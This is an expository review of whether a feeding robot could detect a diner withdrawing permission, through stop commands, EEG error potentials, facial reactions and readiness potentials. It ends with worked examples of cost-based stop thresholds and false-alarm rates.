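If a diner has used a feeding robot's stop command successfully all week but gives no signal today, they may be content, asleep, distracted or temporarily unable to use the interface. The robot cannot distinguish between these cases. The interface could partly resolve this by prompting the diner to give the command before each meal, when a failed attempt would do no harm. If the diner could not give it, a caregiver would know not to rely on the command that day.

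### Whether the person understood the question

A correctly decoded "no" may still not answer the question asked, because the patient could have misheard it, forgotten the first half or responded to a single word. Glannon (2014), in *Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces*, argues that a "yes" or "no" from a brain-computer interface does not show that a patient can make an informed decision, which also requires understanding what is at stake and weighing it against one's own values. Glannon doubts that even a more advanced interface could prove on its own that a patient has this ability, and thinks some behavioural interaction may be necessary.

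Glannon was mainly concerned with decisions about life-sustaining treatment, which demand much more understanding than refusing a piece of melon, and wrote before the man in the implant study spelled out sentences about his care. The man asked for his head to be higher when visitors came and suggested improvements to the spelling program. These messages show planning and an understanding of his situation that many yes-or-no answers might not. The objection is therefore stronger for people who can give only single answers than for those who can sometimes explain themselves.

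Following a command also requires less mental ability than answering a question about one's wishes. A patient who imagines playing tennis when asked has understood that instruction, but may still be unable to compare having a procedure with not having it, or to remember what they agreed to an hour earlier.

Carers can check for understanding by asking the same thing in opposite ways. Someone who answers "no" to "Do you want to carry on?" should answer "yes" to "Do you want to stop?". If the decoder is biased towards one answer, or the patient always gives the same one, the two replies will contradict each other. Random answers would pass this check half the time, so carers would need to ask several pairs of questions, including some whose answers they already know.

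Decoding errors can make a person who understands perfectly fail a consistency check. If each answer has an 86.6% chance of being decoded correctly, as in the implanted patient's practice sessions, that person's decoded replies to a pair of questions will be consistent only about three-quarters of the time. A carer who required consistency before accepting any objection would therefore miss many real ones.

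The check therefore suits a decoded "yes" better than a decoded "no". A "yes" can count as permission only if there is good evidence that the person understood what they were agreeing to. An objection needs less evidence, as it does under the English research rules. A carer who receives a doubtful "no" can pause the meal and then find out what the diner meant.

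## How accurately unspoken disagreement can be detected

A diner who sends no deliberate signal may still react when a feeding robot does something unwelcome. Researchers have looked for such reactions in people's faces, speech and movements, and in brain activity, where a robot's mistake produces a recognisable wave.

### The brain's response to a mistake

An error-related potential can follow a person's own slip, another person's mistake or a machine's misreading of a command. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, reviewed more than a decade of attempts to use this response in machines. When someone presses the wrong key, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp dips within 50 to 100 milliseconds. The response comes later when a machine makes the mistake, because the person has to notice it first. Subtracting the average response to correct actions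 from the average response to errors leaves a positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the machine acts, a larger negative peak at about 250 and a larger positive one at about 320.

A common explanation is that the response marks a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened. The response still appeared, though it was smaller, in experiments where the machine was wrong 40% or 50% of the time. Chavarriaga and colleagues conclude that the rarity of errors affects the response but cannot fully explain it. The response also tends to be weaker in people who only watch a device than in people who control it, and a diner being fed is mostly watching.

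### Detecting a single response

These waves are averages over many trials, but a stop detector has to recognise a single response as it happens. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) attempted this with 15 healthy volunteers in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control*. Each volunteer steered a robot arm towards a target by sliding one hand across a table. In 30% of trials, the arm froze partway and rose five centimetres.

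To train the decoder, the researchers took the voltage at 61 electrodes between 300 and 750 milliseconds after each error, and at comparable moments in trials without one. They compressed the thousands of readings from each trial into about 140 numbers and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of trial apart. In live use, the classifier estimated the probability of an error from a new stretch of EEG every 18 milliseconds. Two consecutive estimates above a threshold counted as a detection. The researchers tried 41 thresholds on each person's training data and kept the one with the highest product of sensitivity and specificity.

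In the live test, sensitivity averaged 70.0% and specificity 86.8%. Specificity was measured over whole trials lasting about two seconds, so 13.2% of the trials without an error contained at least one false detection. At that rate, a robot would stop wrongly about four times in every minute of movement. The sensitivity figure slightly understates how well the decoder detected errors, because a false detection before the error made the whole trial count as a miss. The researchers hid false detections from the volunteers to avoid interrupting the experiment, so the test could not show how people's brain responses would change if a robot kept halting for no reason.

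The classifier looked for a pattern that ended 750 milliseconds after the error, and most detections came within a second. This is faster than waiting for the two-second recordings that Kim and colleagues used, but a deliberate response can be just as fast. *Advancing passive BCIs* (Pan, Zander and Klug, 2024) used recordings of eight people wearing a motorised brace that moved one arm and sometimes briefly reversed direction. The wearers squeezed a ball with the other hand when they noticed a reversal, typically after 0.75 seconds. A diner in conversation would probably react more slowly, because the wearers were waiting for errors, but EEG may still save little time for someone who can squeeze a ball.

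### New people, new days and ordinary distractions

*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 laboratory studies and found average accuracies between 54% and 87.2%. In most of the studies, the researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes at random in 20–35% of trials. A program that never reported an error would be right in 65–80% of the trials in those studies.

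Accuracy varies widely between people. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, sensitivity with a simulated robot was 100% for one person and 86% for another, and specificity was 98% for one and 79% for another. With a real robot, balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) averaged 90% but ranged from 73% to 98%, so a person cannot know in advance how accurate detection will be for them.

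Results can be much worse when people make mistakes naturally. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a study in which nine people typed numbers dictated by a computer and mistyped at most 3.58% of the keystrokes. A decoder trained on the same person detected 68.72% of the errors, but it also wrongly flagged almost half the correct keystrokes (a specificity of 51.68%). When the researchers trained it on other people, specificity fell to 49.45%. There were probably too few errors to train it well, and withdrawals of permission would be rarer still. In another study of people's own errors, which used a laboratory choice task, sensitivity and specificity were above 87.5%.

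Decoders often do worse on a new person because the size and timing of the brain response vary between people. The datasets for testing this are small. *ERP-XTTN (2026)* uses two public ones, with six and eleven people. Attention and fatigue can also change one person's signal during a session. *Detection of Error-Related Potentials in Stroke Patients from EEG* notes that these changes may be pronounced in people with neurological conditions, and that decoders generally work best when calibrated on the user's own data from the same day.

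Evidence is mixed on whether decoders stay accurate over time. Pan and colleagues cite a study of people doing several tasks at once, in which EEG decoders became significantly less accurate over five days within a month. But Chavarriaga and colleagues report that some decoders of error-related potentials worked just as well several months after calibration. Pan and colleagues' own decoder had a false alarm rate of 1.7% after three months without recalibration, although the live test involved only one person. These potentials may be more stable than many other EEG patterns, but few people have taken part in long-term tests.

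An ordinary meal would add other difficulties. In the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the response weakened when people did mental arithmetic while steering a robot, and when they grew bored during a long task. A diner following a conversation, or twenty minutes into an uneventful meal, might therefore respond less to a mistake. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* that decoding also gets harder when sight, sound and touch give conflicting information. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) write in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* that the influence of context on detection remains poorly understood, especially when people do several things at once.

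Many decoders also have an easier task than a stop detector would, because they are given the time of the robot's action and analyse only the next second or so. *Error-Related Negativity-Based Robot-Assisted Stroke Rehabilitation System* describes a detector that had to find error responses in ongoing brain activity. It missed 64% of them. A stricter detection rule reduced false detections but also lost many correct ones.

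Implanted electrodes do not remove the trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false positives. In *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups*, researchers used electrodes implanted in two monkeys and set thresholds to keep false positives below 5%. Their most consistent classifier then caught between 36% and 78% of errors, depending on the animal, the day and the movement.

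| Study | Situation | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopes-Dias and colleagues | 15 people steering a robot arm, live detection | 70.0% | 86.8% per two-second trial |
| Typing study in Chavarriaga and colleagues | Nine people making natural typing errors | 68.7% | 51.7% |
| Choice task in Chavarriaga and colleagues | 16 people making their own errors | Above 87.5% | Above 87.5% |
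| *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces* | Two monkeys with implants, one classifier | 36–78% | 95–97% |

People with severe paralysis, who could benefit most, have rarely taken part in studies. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe one encouraging study of six people with motor disabilities, five of whom had ALS. The participants with ALS had error responses similar to healthy people's. Using these responses to correct a spelling program improved its performance about half as much for the disabled participants as for able-bodied people of similar age.

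### Training robots on recorded reactions

Three works from 2025 describe two experiments that trained robots on error-related potentials, both using the same public recording of 12 people. Kim and colleagues used the recording in July, and Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), reports that experiment at greater length. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) reports the second experiment, from November.

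The brain signals came from 12 people who had watched a real robot behave unexpectedly in an earlier study by Ehrlich and Cheng. Their signals later helped to train a simulated robot arm, which none of them saw, to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles to a goal. For each person, the researchers used a decoder trained on data from the other eleven. In July, its accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, although for some people it was only slightly better than chance.

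Both experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In the November version, the total reward was

r = r_task + α(0.5 − p)

where r_task rewards success and penalises collisions, p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that a person would see the latest action as an error, and α sets how much the brain signal counts. An action that looked wrong (p above 0.5) therefore lost reward, and one that looked right gained some.

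In the July experiment, the arm never succeeded late in training with only occasional rewards for the task itself. It succeeded 39% of the time when brain signals were added, and 54% with detailed rewards designed by hand instead. In the November experiment, it succeeded 22% of the time without brain signals and 37% when their weight, α, was 0.3. At 0.5, success fell to 14%, although the arm also had the fewest collisions. Kim, Shin and Jang think that too much weight on a noisy signal made it overly cautious. The heaviest weight tested in July, 0.7, worked best, but that experiment calculated the reward differently, so a good weight for one set-up may not suit another. Results also varied widely between runs, and in every November condition the standard deviation of the success rate was larger than the average.

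Replaying old recordings raises a more basic problem, which is how to match a brain response to an action the person never saw. Kim, Shin and Jang write that the program streamed the recorded segments in sequence, but do not explain how it matched a segment to what the arm had just done. If it chose error responses after bad movements, it must have identified those movements without using the person's brain response. If it ignored the movements, the feedback contained no information about which ones were bad. Either way, the experiments do not show that a robot can learn from a person who is watching it.

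Earlier studies did use live observers. The review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* lists several. In one, *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, people watched a real robot arm point at positions on a transparent panel two metres away. The arm could move only left, right, up or down. The 2025 experiments used a much more complex task but had no live observer, so neither approach has yet shown live learning of the kind of movement a feeding robot makes.

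### Why learning tolerates mistakes that stopping does not

A robot that learns can combine many unreliable judgements of the same action. Suppose the robot tries a movement 20 times, and its decoder has the 70% sensitivity and 86.8% specificity that Lopes-Dias and colleagues reported. The decoder would flag the movement as wrong about 14 times if it was wrong and about three times if it was right. If the decoder's mistakes were independent, a robot that rejected any movement with eight or more flags would misjudge fewer than one movement in 300.

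A stop detector cannot wait for 20 bites. With the same decoder, it would miss three in ten error responses and wrongly interrupt about one in eight acceptable movements. The person notices every unnecessary interruption, whereas a wrong training signal may have no visible effect. Chavarriaga and colleagues mention a spelling program that corrected itself when it detected an error response. Some users whose responses it decoded well still preferred it without the corrections.

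A better decoder still improves learning. In gesture-learning studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, robots learned much better from people whose error responses were easier to detect, with correlations of about 0.87 to 0.97. Repetition does not remove a consistent bias. If a feeding robot startles a diner whenever it moves quickly, it could learn to move slowly even though the diner likes getting the food sooner, and more training would only reinforce this mistake.

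A deliberate signal can compensate for a weak decoder. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a robot that chose where to drill while a person supervised it. In a test with two people, the decoder was right only about 54% of the time, but they could also correct the robot with a hand gesture. The two methods together led to the correct target 97.3% of the time. The diner's robot could likewise use EEG alongside a stop button.

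### Visible reactions, in the laboratory and outside it

People also frown, laugh or lean forward when a robot makes a mistake. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot that used cameras and a microphone to monitor for such reactions. It paused if it had moved recently and more than half of the last four seconds of facial movement looked like a response to an error. It could also pause after an ambiguous remark. It then asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person said nothing was wrong, it temporarily became less sensitive.

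Fourteen people worked with a robot that watched for their reactions to its errors, and another 14 with one that relied on them to report errors aloud. The first robot detected all the errors its users noticed, but it needed spoken reports for many of them. Reactions accounted for 38.5% of detections when people built a bench and 53.8% when they packed boxes. The camera and microphone might have picked up a few more reactions if people had not spoken first. The researchers reported no false-alarm rate, so specificity is unknown.

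Detection from reactions was not always faster than detection from spoken reports. In the bench task, detection took an average of 7.7 seconds from reactions and 9.8 seconds from spoken reports to the same robot. In the packing task, it took 5.4 seconds from reactions and 4.0 seconds from reports, a difference that was not statistically significant. All of these times are too long to stop a fork close to the mouth.

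The robot's question may be more useful than its speed. One participant had not planned to report a mistake but did when the robot asked. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had made a mistake and was relieved when it detected the mistake itself. A diner who does not want to seem ungrateful might also find answering a question easier than complaining.

In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. Forty-nine people used it and experienced 43 errors, visibly reacting to all but one (97.67%). The researchers got this figure by studying the videos afterwards and marking the errors themselves. They did not run an automatic detector, so the figure is not a detection rate and cannot be compared with the laboratory results. The first reaction came an average of 18.8 seconds after the error became visible,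 but the delay varied greatly.

The videos also show why a detector would struggle, because several reactions were about as common when nothing had gone wrong.

| Behaviour | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
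| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, since an interaction lasted several minutes and left more time for a smile than an error did. But a smile or a remark clearly reveals little by itself. People often looked away because someone was passing by, which is one possible reason the diner turned their head. Grimaces were much more specific but accompanied only about a fifth of the errors. Nobody grimaced outside errors, but that result comes from just 39 interactions and is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

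The public setting also distracted people from the robot. In 38% of interactions, someone used a phone for something other than filming, and some people who came back several times stopped watching the robot closely. Groups reacted more than individuals and volunteered details about 95.65% of errors, compared with 15% for people alone. But groups also spoke 4.18 irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with 0.10 for people alone. A feeding robot at a shared table might therefore get more useful remarks, but also far more unrelated conversation to filter out.

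### Faces, pulse and sweat

Facial movements are also a poor guide to specific feelings. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people express the same emotion in different ways, that similar expressions can go with different emotions, and that a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion. A diner who scowls may be angry with the robot or concentrating on what a friend is saying.

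Disagreement is not an emotion, so a program that recognised emotions perfectly would still miss someone's calm decision that they have had enough to eat.

Heart rate and skin conductance indicate even less about the cause of a reaction. Engineers use them, together with breathing and skin temperature, to estimate stress, workload and emotion. Achanccaray and colleagues note that a robot can cause stress by being close to someone, moving unpredictably or making a task more complex. Workers may also feel pressure because a system is monitoring their performance. A diner's pulse could therefore rise because the fork is near their face, as they agreed it would be, or because they know sensors are recording them.

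Comparing the diner's pulse with their own usual level would help account for differences between people, but it would not show why the pulse changed. Checking whether the robot has just moved, as Stiber and colleagues' laboratory robot did, rules out some causes unrelated to the robot. This check cannot distinguish a diner who finds the approaching fork unpleasant from one who wants it taken away.

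### From noticing an error to withdrawing permission

An error-related potential does not show whether the person wants the robot to stop. The signal that would halt a feeding robot had the opposite use in Lopes-Dias and colleagues' experiment, where the error was an unwanted stop. When the classifier detected the volunteer's response, the robot gave back control so that the volunteer could finish the movement.

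If a feeding robot stopped by mistake, the diner might have an error response to the stop, which the robot could misinterpret as confirmation that it was right to stop. To avoid this, the robot would have to ignore error responses that follow its own stops and ask the diner whether to continue.

The labels in these studies also depend on what researchers regard as an error. *Should robots display what they hear?* notes that researchers usually decide this themselves, even though participants may find a technical error entirely appropriate. Conversely, some people mistook the coffee robot's deliberately tight grip on the cup for an error. Some returning users also reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong, with one saying, "Oh it worked this time". A detector of surprise could easily confuse that reaction with an objection.

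Even a perfect error detector would miss any withdrawal that did not follow an error. A diner may become full or tired, or decide to talk instead of eating, while the robot does everything correctly. A diner who sees the robot drop a piece of melon may still want it to try again. Researchers would therefore need to measure both how often a withdrawal comes with an error response and how often an error response comes with a withdrawal.

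The first limits how many withdrawals a detector can catch. If q is the share of withdrawals that produce an error response, s the decoder's sensitivity to that response and f its false positive rate, the share of withdrawals detected is

D = qs + (1 − q)f

Lopes-Dias and colleagues' figures give an s of 0.70 and an f of 0.132 for each two-second trial. If q, the share of withdrawals that produce an error response, were one half, the robot would detect about 42% of withdrawals within such a period, including nearly 7 percentage points by chance. One half is only an illustration, because none of these studies measured q.

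In the 13 studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the triggers included wrong guesses, dropped objects, wrong turns and unexpected stops, but never a person withdrawing permission. The 2025 training experiments and both of Stiber and colleagues' studies also concerned robot errors. These results can show how well a machine detects that someone has noticed a problem, but not how well it detects that they no longer agree.

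Researchers could measure how accurately a decoder detects withdrawn permission by letting people pause or end a robot-fed meal whenever they liked and asking them to mark the moment they changed their mind. The data would need to include welcome surprises, mistakes that people did not mind and withdrawals that did not follow a mistake. A robot could collect more examples in everyday use by pausing to ask whether to continue, since each answer would show what the preceding reaction had meant. For a diner who cannot answer, the robot would have to rely on a decoder trained on other people.

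## Whether a brain signal shows that a decision has been made

Even a decoder that read its signal perfectly would detect changes of mind only if that signal reliably marked them. Neuroscientists have studied this kind of link between a brain signal and a decision most closely in a much simpler case, the decision to move.

### The readiness potential

Before someone voluntarily moves a hand or foot, the voltage over the brain's motor areas slowly becomes more negative. This change, called the readiness potential, can begin more than a second before the movement. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke described it in 1965.

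In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet asked people to move a wrist whenever they liked and to note on a clock when they first felt they had decided to. Lavazza (2016, *Free Will and Neuroscience*) recounts that the readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity, began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the feeling of deciding came about 350 milliseconds after that. Some scientists concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding. If so, a decoder could detect a decision before the person knew of it. But if the build-up can begin and then fade without a decision, a machine that acts on it will sometimes act when the person has not decided anything.

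### Cancelling a movement after the build-up begins

*The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016) reports a Berlin experiment that tested whether a brain signal shows that a decision has been made. Schultze-Kraft's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (2016), describes it in detail. Ten people played a game against a computer, averaging 326 rounds each. When a light turned green, they waited about two seconds and could then press a foot button whenever they liked. They won the round if they pressed it while the light was green. If the light turned red, they had to keep still.

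In stage 1, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used the EEG from this stage to train a classifier to recognise the last 1.2 seconds before a movement. In stage 2, the classifier scored the latest 1.2 seconds of EEG every 10 milliseconds, and the light turned red as soon as the score crossed a threshold. The players did not know about this change. Before stage 3, the researchers told them that the computer was trying to predict their movements and asked them to be unpredictable.

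| Outcome of the round | Stage 1 (random) | Stage 2 (classifier) | Stage 3 (classifier, players told) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed with no red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed despite a red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Started moving, then stopped | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Red light, no movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Whether players could still stop depended on when the light turned red relative to the first activity in the calf muscle. When they pressed the button despite a red light, the light had nearly always come after the muscle became active. When they started moving but stopped, the light had come as early as 200 milliseconds before muscle activity began. When it came earlier than that, they hardly ever moved.

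The classifier did make earlier predictions, so a lack of them does not explain this result. In some rounds of stages 2 and 3, the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green, and many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement. So when an early prediction did turn the light red, players had probably cancelled a movement they were preparing.

Some of the rounds without movement must also have been false alarms. The researchers looked for cancelled movements among them using a separate sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms. A program trained on this sign detected preparation with 58.9% accuracy in these rounds, compared with 50.5% before the random red lights of stage 1 and about 65% when players did move. At least some players had therefore been preparing to move, but the result is too weak to show how many.

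In stage 2, the light turned red in about 68% of rounds, and in half of those the player never moved. A machine that pressed the button whenever it detected the signal would have pressed it in all of these rounds. Some of the players who never moved would have pressed the button if the light had stayed green, so half is not the machine's error rate.

The limit of about 200 milliseconds, called the point of no return, partly reflects how long people take to respond to a light. A nerve signal takes only 25–30 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the calf, but the player also has to see the light and cancel the movement. *Probing for Intentions* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2019) reports that an earlier experiment using sounds put the limit at about 130 milliseconds.

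Even after this point, people can sometimes stop a movement before it has any effect. In *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, Ramawat, Marc and colleagues (2024) asked 19 people to lift a finger from a mouse button on one signal but keep it down if a second signal followed. In an average of 42 trials per person, the finger began to ease off and then pressed down again without releasing the button.

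In *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (2016), Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues note that the point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next, and that it may be impossible to tell when someone has passed it. They conclude that "no critical actions should be triggered in this way", because the person would lose the chance to reconsider.

The warning also applies to a system the team had helped develop, which detects that a driver is about to brake in an emergency. In a simulator, they estimated that it could save about 130 milliseconds, or 3.7 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. But a driver preparing to brake may realise that steering around the obstacle would be better. The team also suggests using the signal to tighten the seat belts, which would matter much less than braking if the driver then chose to steer.

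### Whether the build-up reflects a decision

The Berlin experiment does not show when players decided to move. Schultze-Kraft notes that the results fit a decision made either 1,000 or 200 milliseconds before the movement. In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the early part of the readiness potential is random activity that happens to be building up, not a decision.

In their model, a quantity x represents how close the brain is to starting a movement. Over each short time step Δt, it changes by

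Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

Here I is a weak, steady push towards moving, and k sets how quickly the accumulated activity, x, leaks away. The person moves when x reaches a threshold. Most of the time x wanders below the threshold, until a run of random increases carries it across.

The smooth build-up then comes largely from how researchers calculate the average. They line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average backwards from there. Every recording ends with x crossing the threshold, so the average rises towards that point even if the person had planned nothing a second earlier. Researchers leave out similar rises that faded, because no movement followed to mark them. On this account, the commitment to move comes when x crosses the threshold, about 200 milliseconds before the movement.

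Some independent evidence supports this. The review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports that people are more likely to start a movement, and react faster to outside signals, when their motor areas are already more excitable. This suggests a general state of readiness that makes any movement more likely. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, later refined the model to account for brain noise being correlated over time. Neuroscientists still disagree about what the readiness potential reflects.

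The dispute matters for anyone training a detector of withdrawn permission. If the training data included only the moments before diners stopped a meal, the detector might learn a pattern that also occurs many times when they carry on eating. Researchers would need long recordings of diners who keep eating to find out how often the pattern occurs without a stop.

### A signal people could not suppress

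If people could control their readiness potential, they could hide it from a machine or use it to send a message. In *Suppress Me if You Can* (Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues, 2021), 19 people pressed a pedal 300 times each. After each press, a screen showed them a score for the size of the readiness potential that preceded it, and they tried to find a mental strategy that lowered the score.

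The scores did not fall over the 300 trials. The data were about 4.5 times more likely if there was no decline than if there was one, which the researchers call moderate evidence. People might still learn to control the signal with more practice, since paralysed patients have learned to regulate related brain signals over weeks or months.

This makes the readiness potential a poor candidate for a deliberate signal, because a diner probably cannot hold one back while making up their mind. A machine that relied on it would also miss some movements, since about one in five followed a readiness potential less than half the average size, even though nobody had learned to shrink it.

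### Decoding a change of mind during a choice

Implanted electrodes can reveal what an animal is choosing as well as whether it is about to move. In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) trained two monkeys to watch a cloud of moving dots and reach towards a left or right target, depending on which way the dots drifted. A decoder read the activity of cells in two motor areas and updated its estimate of the monkey's choice every 10 milliseconds.

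The estimate was a number d, positive for one side and negative for the other. The probability that the monkey would choose the side with positive values was

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

At d = 3, for example, the probability is about 95%. To test these predictions, the researchers removed the dots as soon as d reached a chosen value, so the monkeys had to answer immediately. The monkeys' choices matched the predicted probabilities to within about 2 percentage points on average.

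The researchers then waited for d to swing from one side to the other before removing the dots. They recorded 2,712 of these apparent changes of mind. As in earlier studies, the swings were more common when the motion was hard to see and early in a trial, and they were more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one. These patterns are good evidence that many of the changes were real, although a monkey cannot confirm that it had preferred the other side a moment earlier.

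After a swing, the average error in the decoder's probabilities rose from 1.7 to 9.3 percentage points for one monkey and from 1.9 to 3.8 for the other. A decoder that is well calibrated for steady choices may therefore be less reliable just after a change of mind, when reliability would matter most for a stop detector.

In another experiment, the researchers briefly strengthened the motion to the left or right. The stronger motion influenced the monkeys less when d was already far from zero, which suggests that they had become more committed to a choice. But commitment seemed to increase gradually, so a designer would still have to choose how much commitment counts as a decision.

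The monkeys were judging what they saw, and whenever motion was visible, one answer was correct and earned a reward. In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015) studied a freer choice, in which two monkeys could reach for either of two equally rewarded targets in a maze. The decoded choice switched sides spontaneously in 13% of free choices, compared with 2% of trials in which only one target was accessible.

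Sometimes a blocked target became accessible partway through a trial. When the monkey then chose that target, presumably after changing its plan, the decoder showed a clear switch in only 40% of trials. It also showed one in 5% of trials in which the monkey kept to the original target. Many of the missing switches probably happened after the analysis window ended, 200 milliseconds before the movement. In other trials the monkey hesitated before reaching for the original target, but the decoded choice stayed steady. A decoder trained to tell one choice from another might likewise fail to detect a diner's doubts.

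### Acting early on "go" and on "stop"

A feeding robot that moved the fork as soon as it detected the diner preparing to ask for a bite would save a fraction of a second. But the diner might have been about to cancel the request, and can't do so once the food is in their mouth. The same problem arises with speech implants. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* compares them with predictive text on a phone, where the user can reject a suggested word before accepting it. Continuous speech leaves no pause for this, so the paper discusses a veto command, similar to the control signal that Sankaran and colleagues recommended.

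People can also reconsider an objection. A diner might begin to attempt the hand movement that means "stop", then realise that the fork is only moving around a glass and let it continue. If the robot had already stopped in response to the preparation for that movement, it would have interrupted a meal the diner still wanted. The diner could usually tell it to carry on, after a few seconds' delay and some annoyance.

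This difference also supports a stop-only rule, provided that the stop is reversible. Emergency braking may not be, because a driver cannot undo a collision with the car behind.

### From movements to permission

All these experiments concern brief movements, whereas permission can depend on reasons and plans that last much longer. A diner may decide over several minutes that they no longer trust the robot but keep sitting still, so there may be no movement for a readiness potential to precede. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues note that even when people do move, the readiness potential is almost absent if the movement follows a deliberate decision about what they value. Withdrawing permission for a good reason is closer to that kind of decision than to pressing a pedal on a whim.

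It is also hard to say when such a decision begins. Verbaarschot and colleagues report that, even for simple movements, the answer depends on the method. People who note the time on a clock place their intention about 0.15 seconds before the movement, while interrupting people with sounds suggests that they can be aware of it about 1.5 seconds before. The researchers think these results fit an intention that develops over time better than one that appears all at once.

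In their own experiment with 16 people, asking participants to report on their intentions made the readiness potential smaller. Asking diners to mark the moment they changed their mind could therefore alter the signal that researchers wanted to record. Researchers could compare these meals with others in which diners stopped the robot when they wished, but in those meals they would know when each diner acted and not when the diner decided.

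## What each kind of error costs and where to set the threshold

A feeding robot can only estimate the probability that a diner has changed their mind, so somebody has to decide how high that probability must be before the robot stops. That threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Stopping by mistake interrupts a meal, but missing a withdrawal puts food into someone's mouth against their will and could make them choke.

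### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the diner has withdrawn permission, C_F the cost of a false stop and C_M the cost of a missed withdrawal. If the robot stops, it is wrong only when the permission still stands, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p)C_F. If it continues, it is wrong only when the permission has ended, so the expected cost of continuing is pC_M. Stopping is the cheaper choice when pC_M is greater than (1 − p)C_F, which rearranges to

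p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a missed withdrawal and a false stop are equally bad, the robot should stop when p, the probability that the person has withdrawn permission, is above 50%. If a missed withdrawal is nine times as bad as a false stop, the robot should stop when p is above 10%.

The general principle comes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which says that a program should estimate the probabilities first and then choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Pauker and Kassirer devised an equivalent formula for doctors who must decide on treatment without a certain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who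 doesn't. Replacing B with C_M and H with C_F gives the robot's threshold.

Doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds looked implausible compared with those they used in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest this is partly because the model left out the decision-maker's own values. They add a weight that lets a patient treat the harms of treatment as more or less important than those of the illness. A diner who hates interruptions could similarly give more weight to false stops, which would raise the threshold.

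They also warn against counting the same harm twice. A designer would do this by treating only distressing changes of mind as withdrawals and then adding that distress to the harm of missing a withdrawal.

The seriousness of each error can also change during a single bite. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that when the seriousness of errors differs from case to case, each case needs its own threshold. While the fork is over the plate, the robot loses little by waiting for better evidence. As the fork nears the mouth, missing a withdrawal becomes more serious, so the threshold should fall.

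### Ten hours of meals

Suppose the diner eats 20 half-hour meals, ten hours in all, and withdraws permission once. The robot checks every five seconds, or 7,200 times. Assume its detector has 98.75% sensitivity and specificity at every check. This is generous, because the figure comes from Kunz and colleagues' test of a deliberately imagined keyword, and detectors of unspoken reactions usually do much worse.

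The permission still stands at 7,199 of the checks, and the detector raises a false alarm at 1.25% of them, or about 90. It has a 98.75% chance of catching the one withdrawal. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

0.9875 / (0.9875 + 90) ≈ 1.1%

Nearly all the alarms are false because withdrawals are so rare. Any interface that people can use whenever they like has this problem. *Automatic artefact removal in a self-paced hybrid brain-computer interface system* points out that the periods when a user intends no command are usually much longer than the periods when they intend one.

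Now assume that a missed withdrawal costs 100 times as much as a false stop. The threshold is then 1/101, or 0.99%. After an alarm, the probability of withdrawal is 1.1%, so the robot should stop, even though nearly all of these stops will be false. Stopping at every alarm costs 91.25 units in total, 90 for the false stops and 1.25 for the small chance of a miss, while ignoring every alarm costs 100.

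Using the detector is only slightly better than ignoring it. If a missed withdrawal were only 90 times as bad as a false stop, ignoring the detector would be better. The result also depends heavily on the other assumptions.

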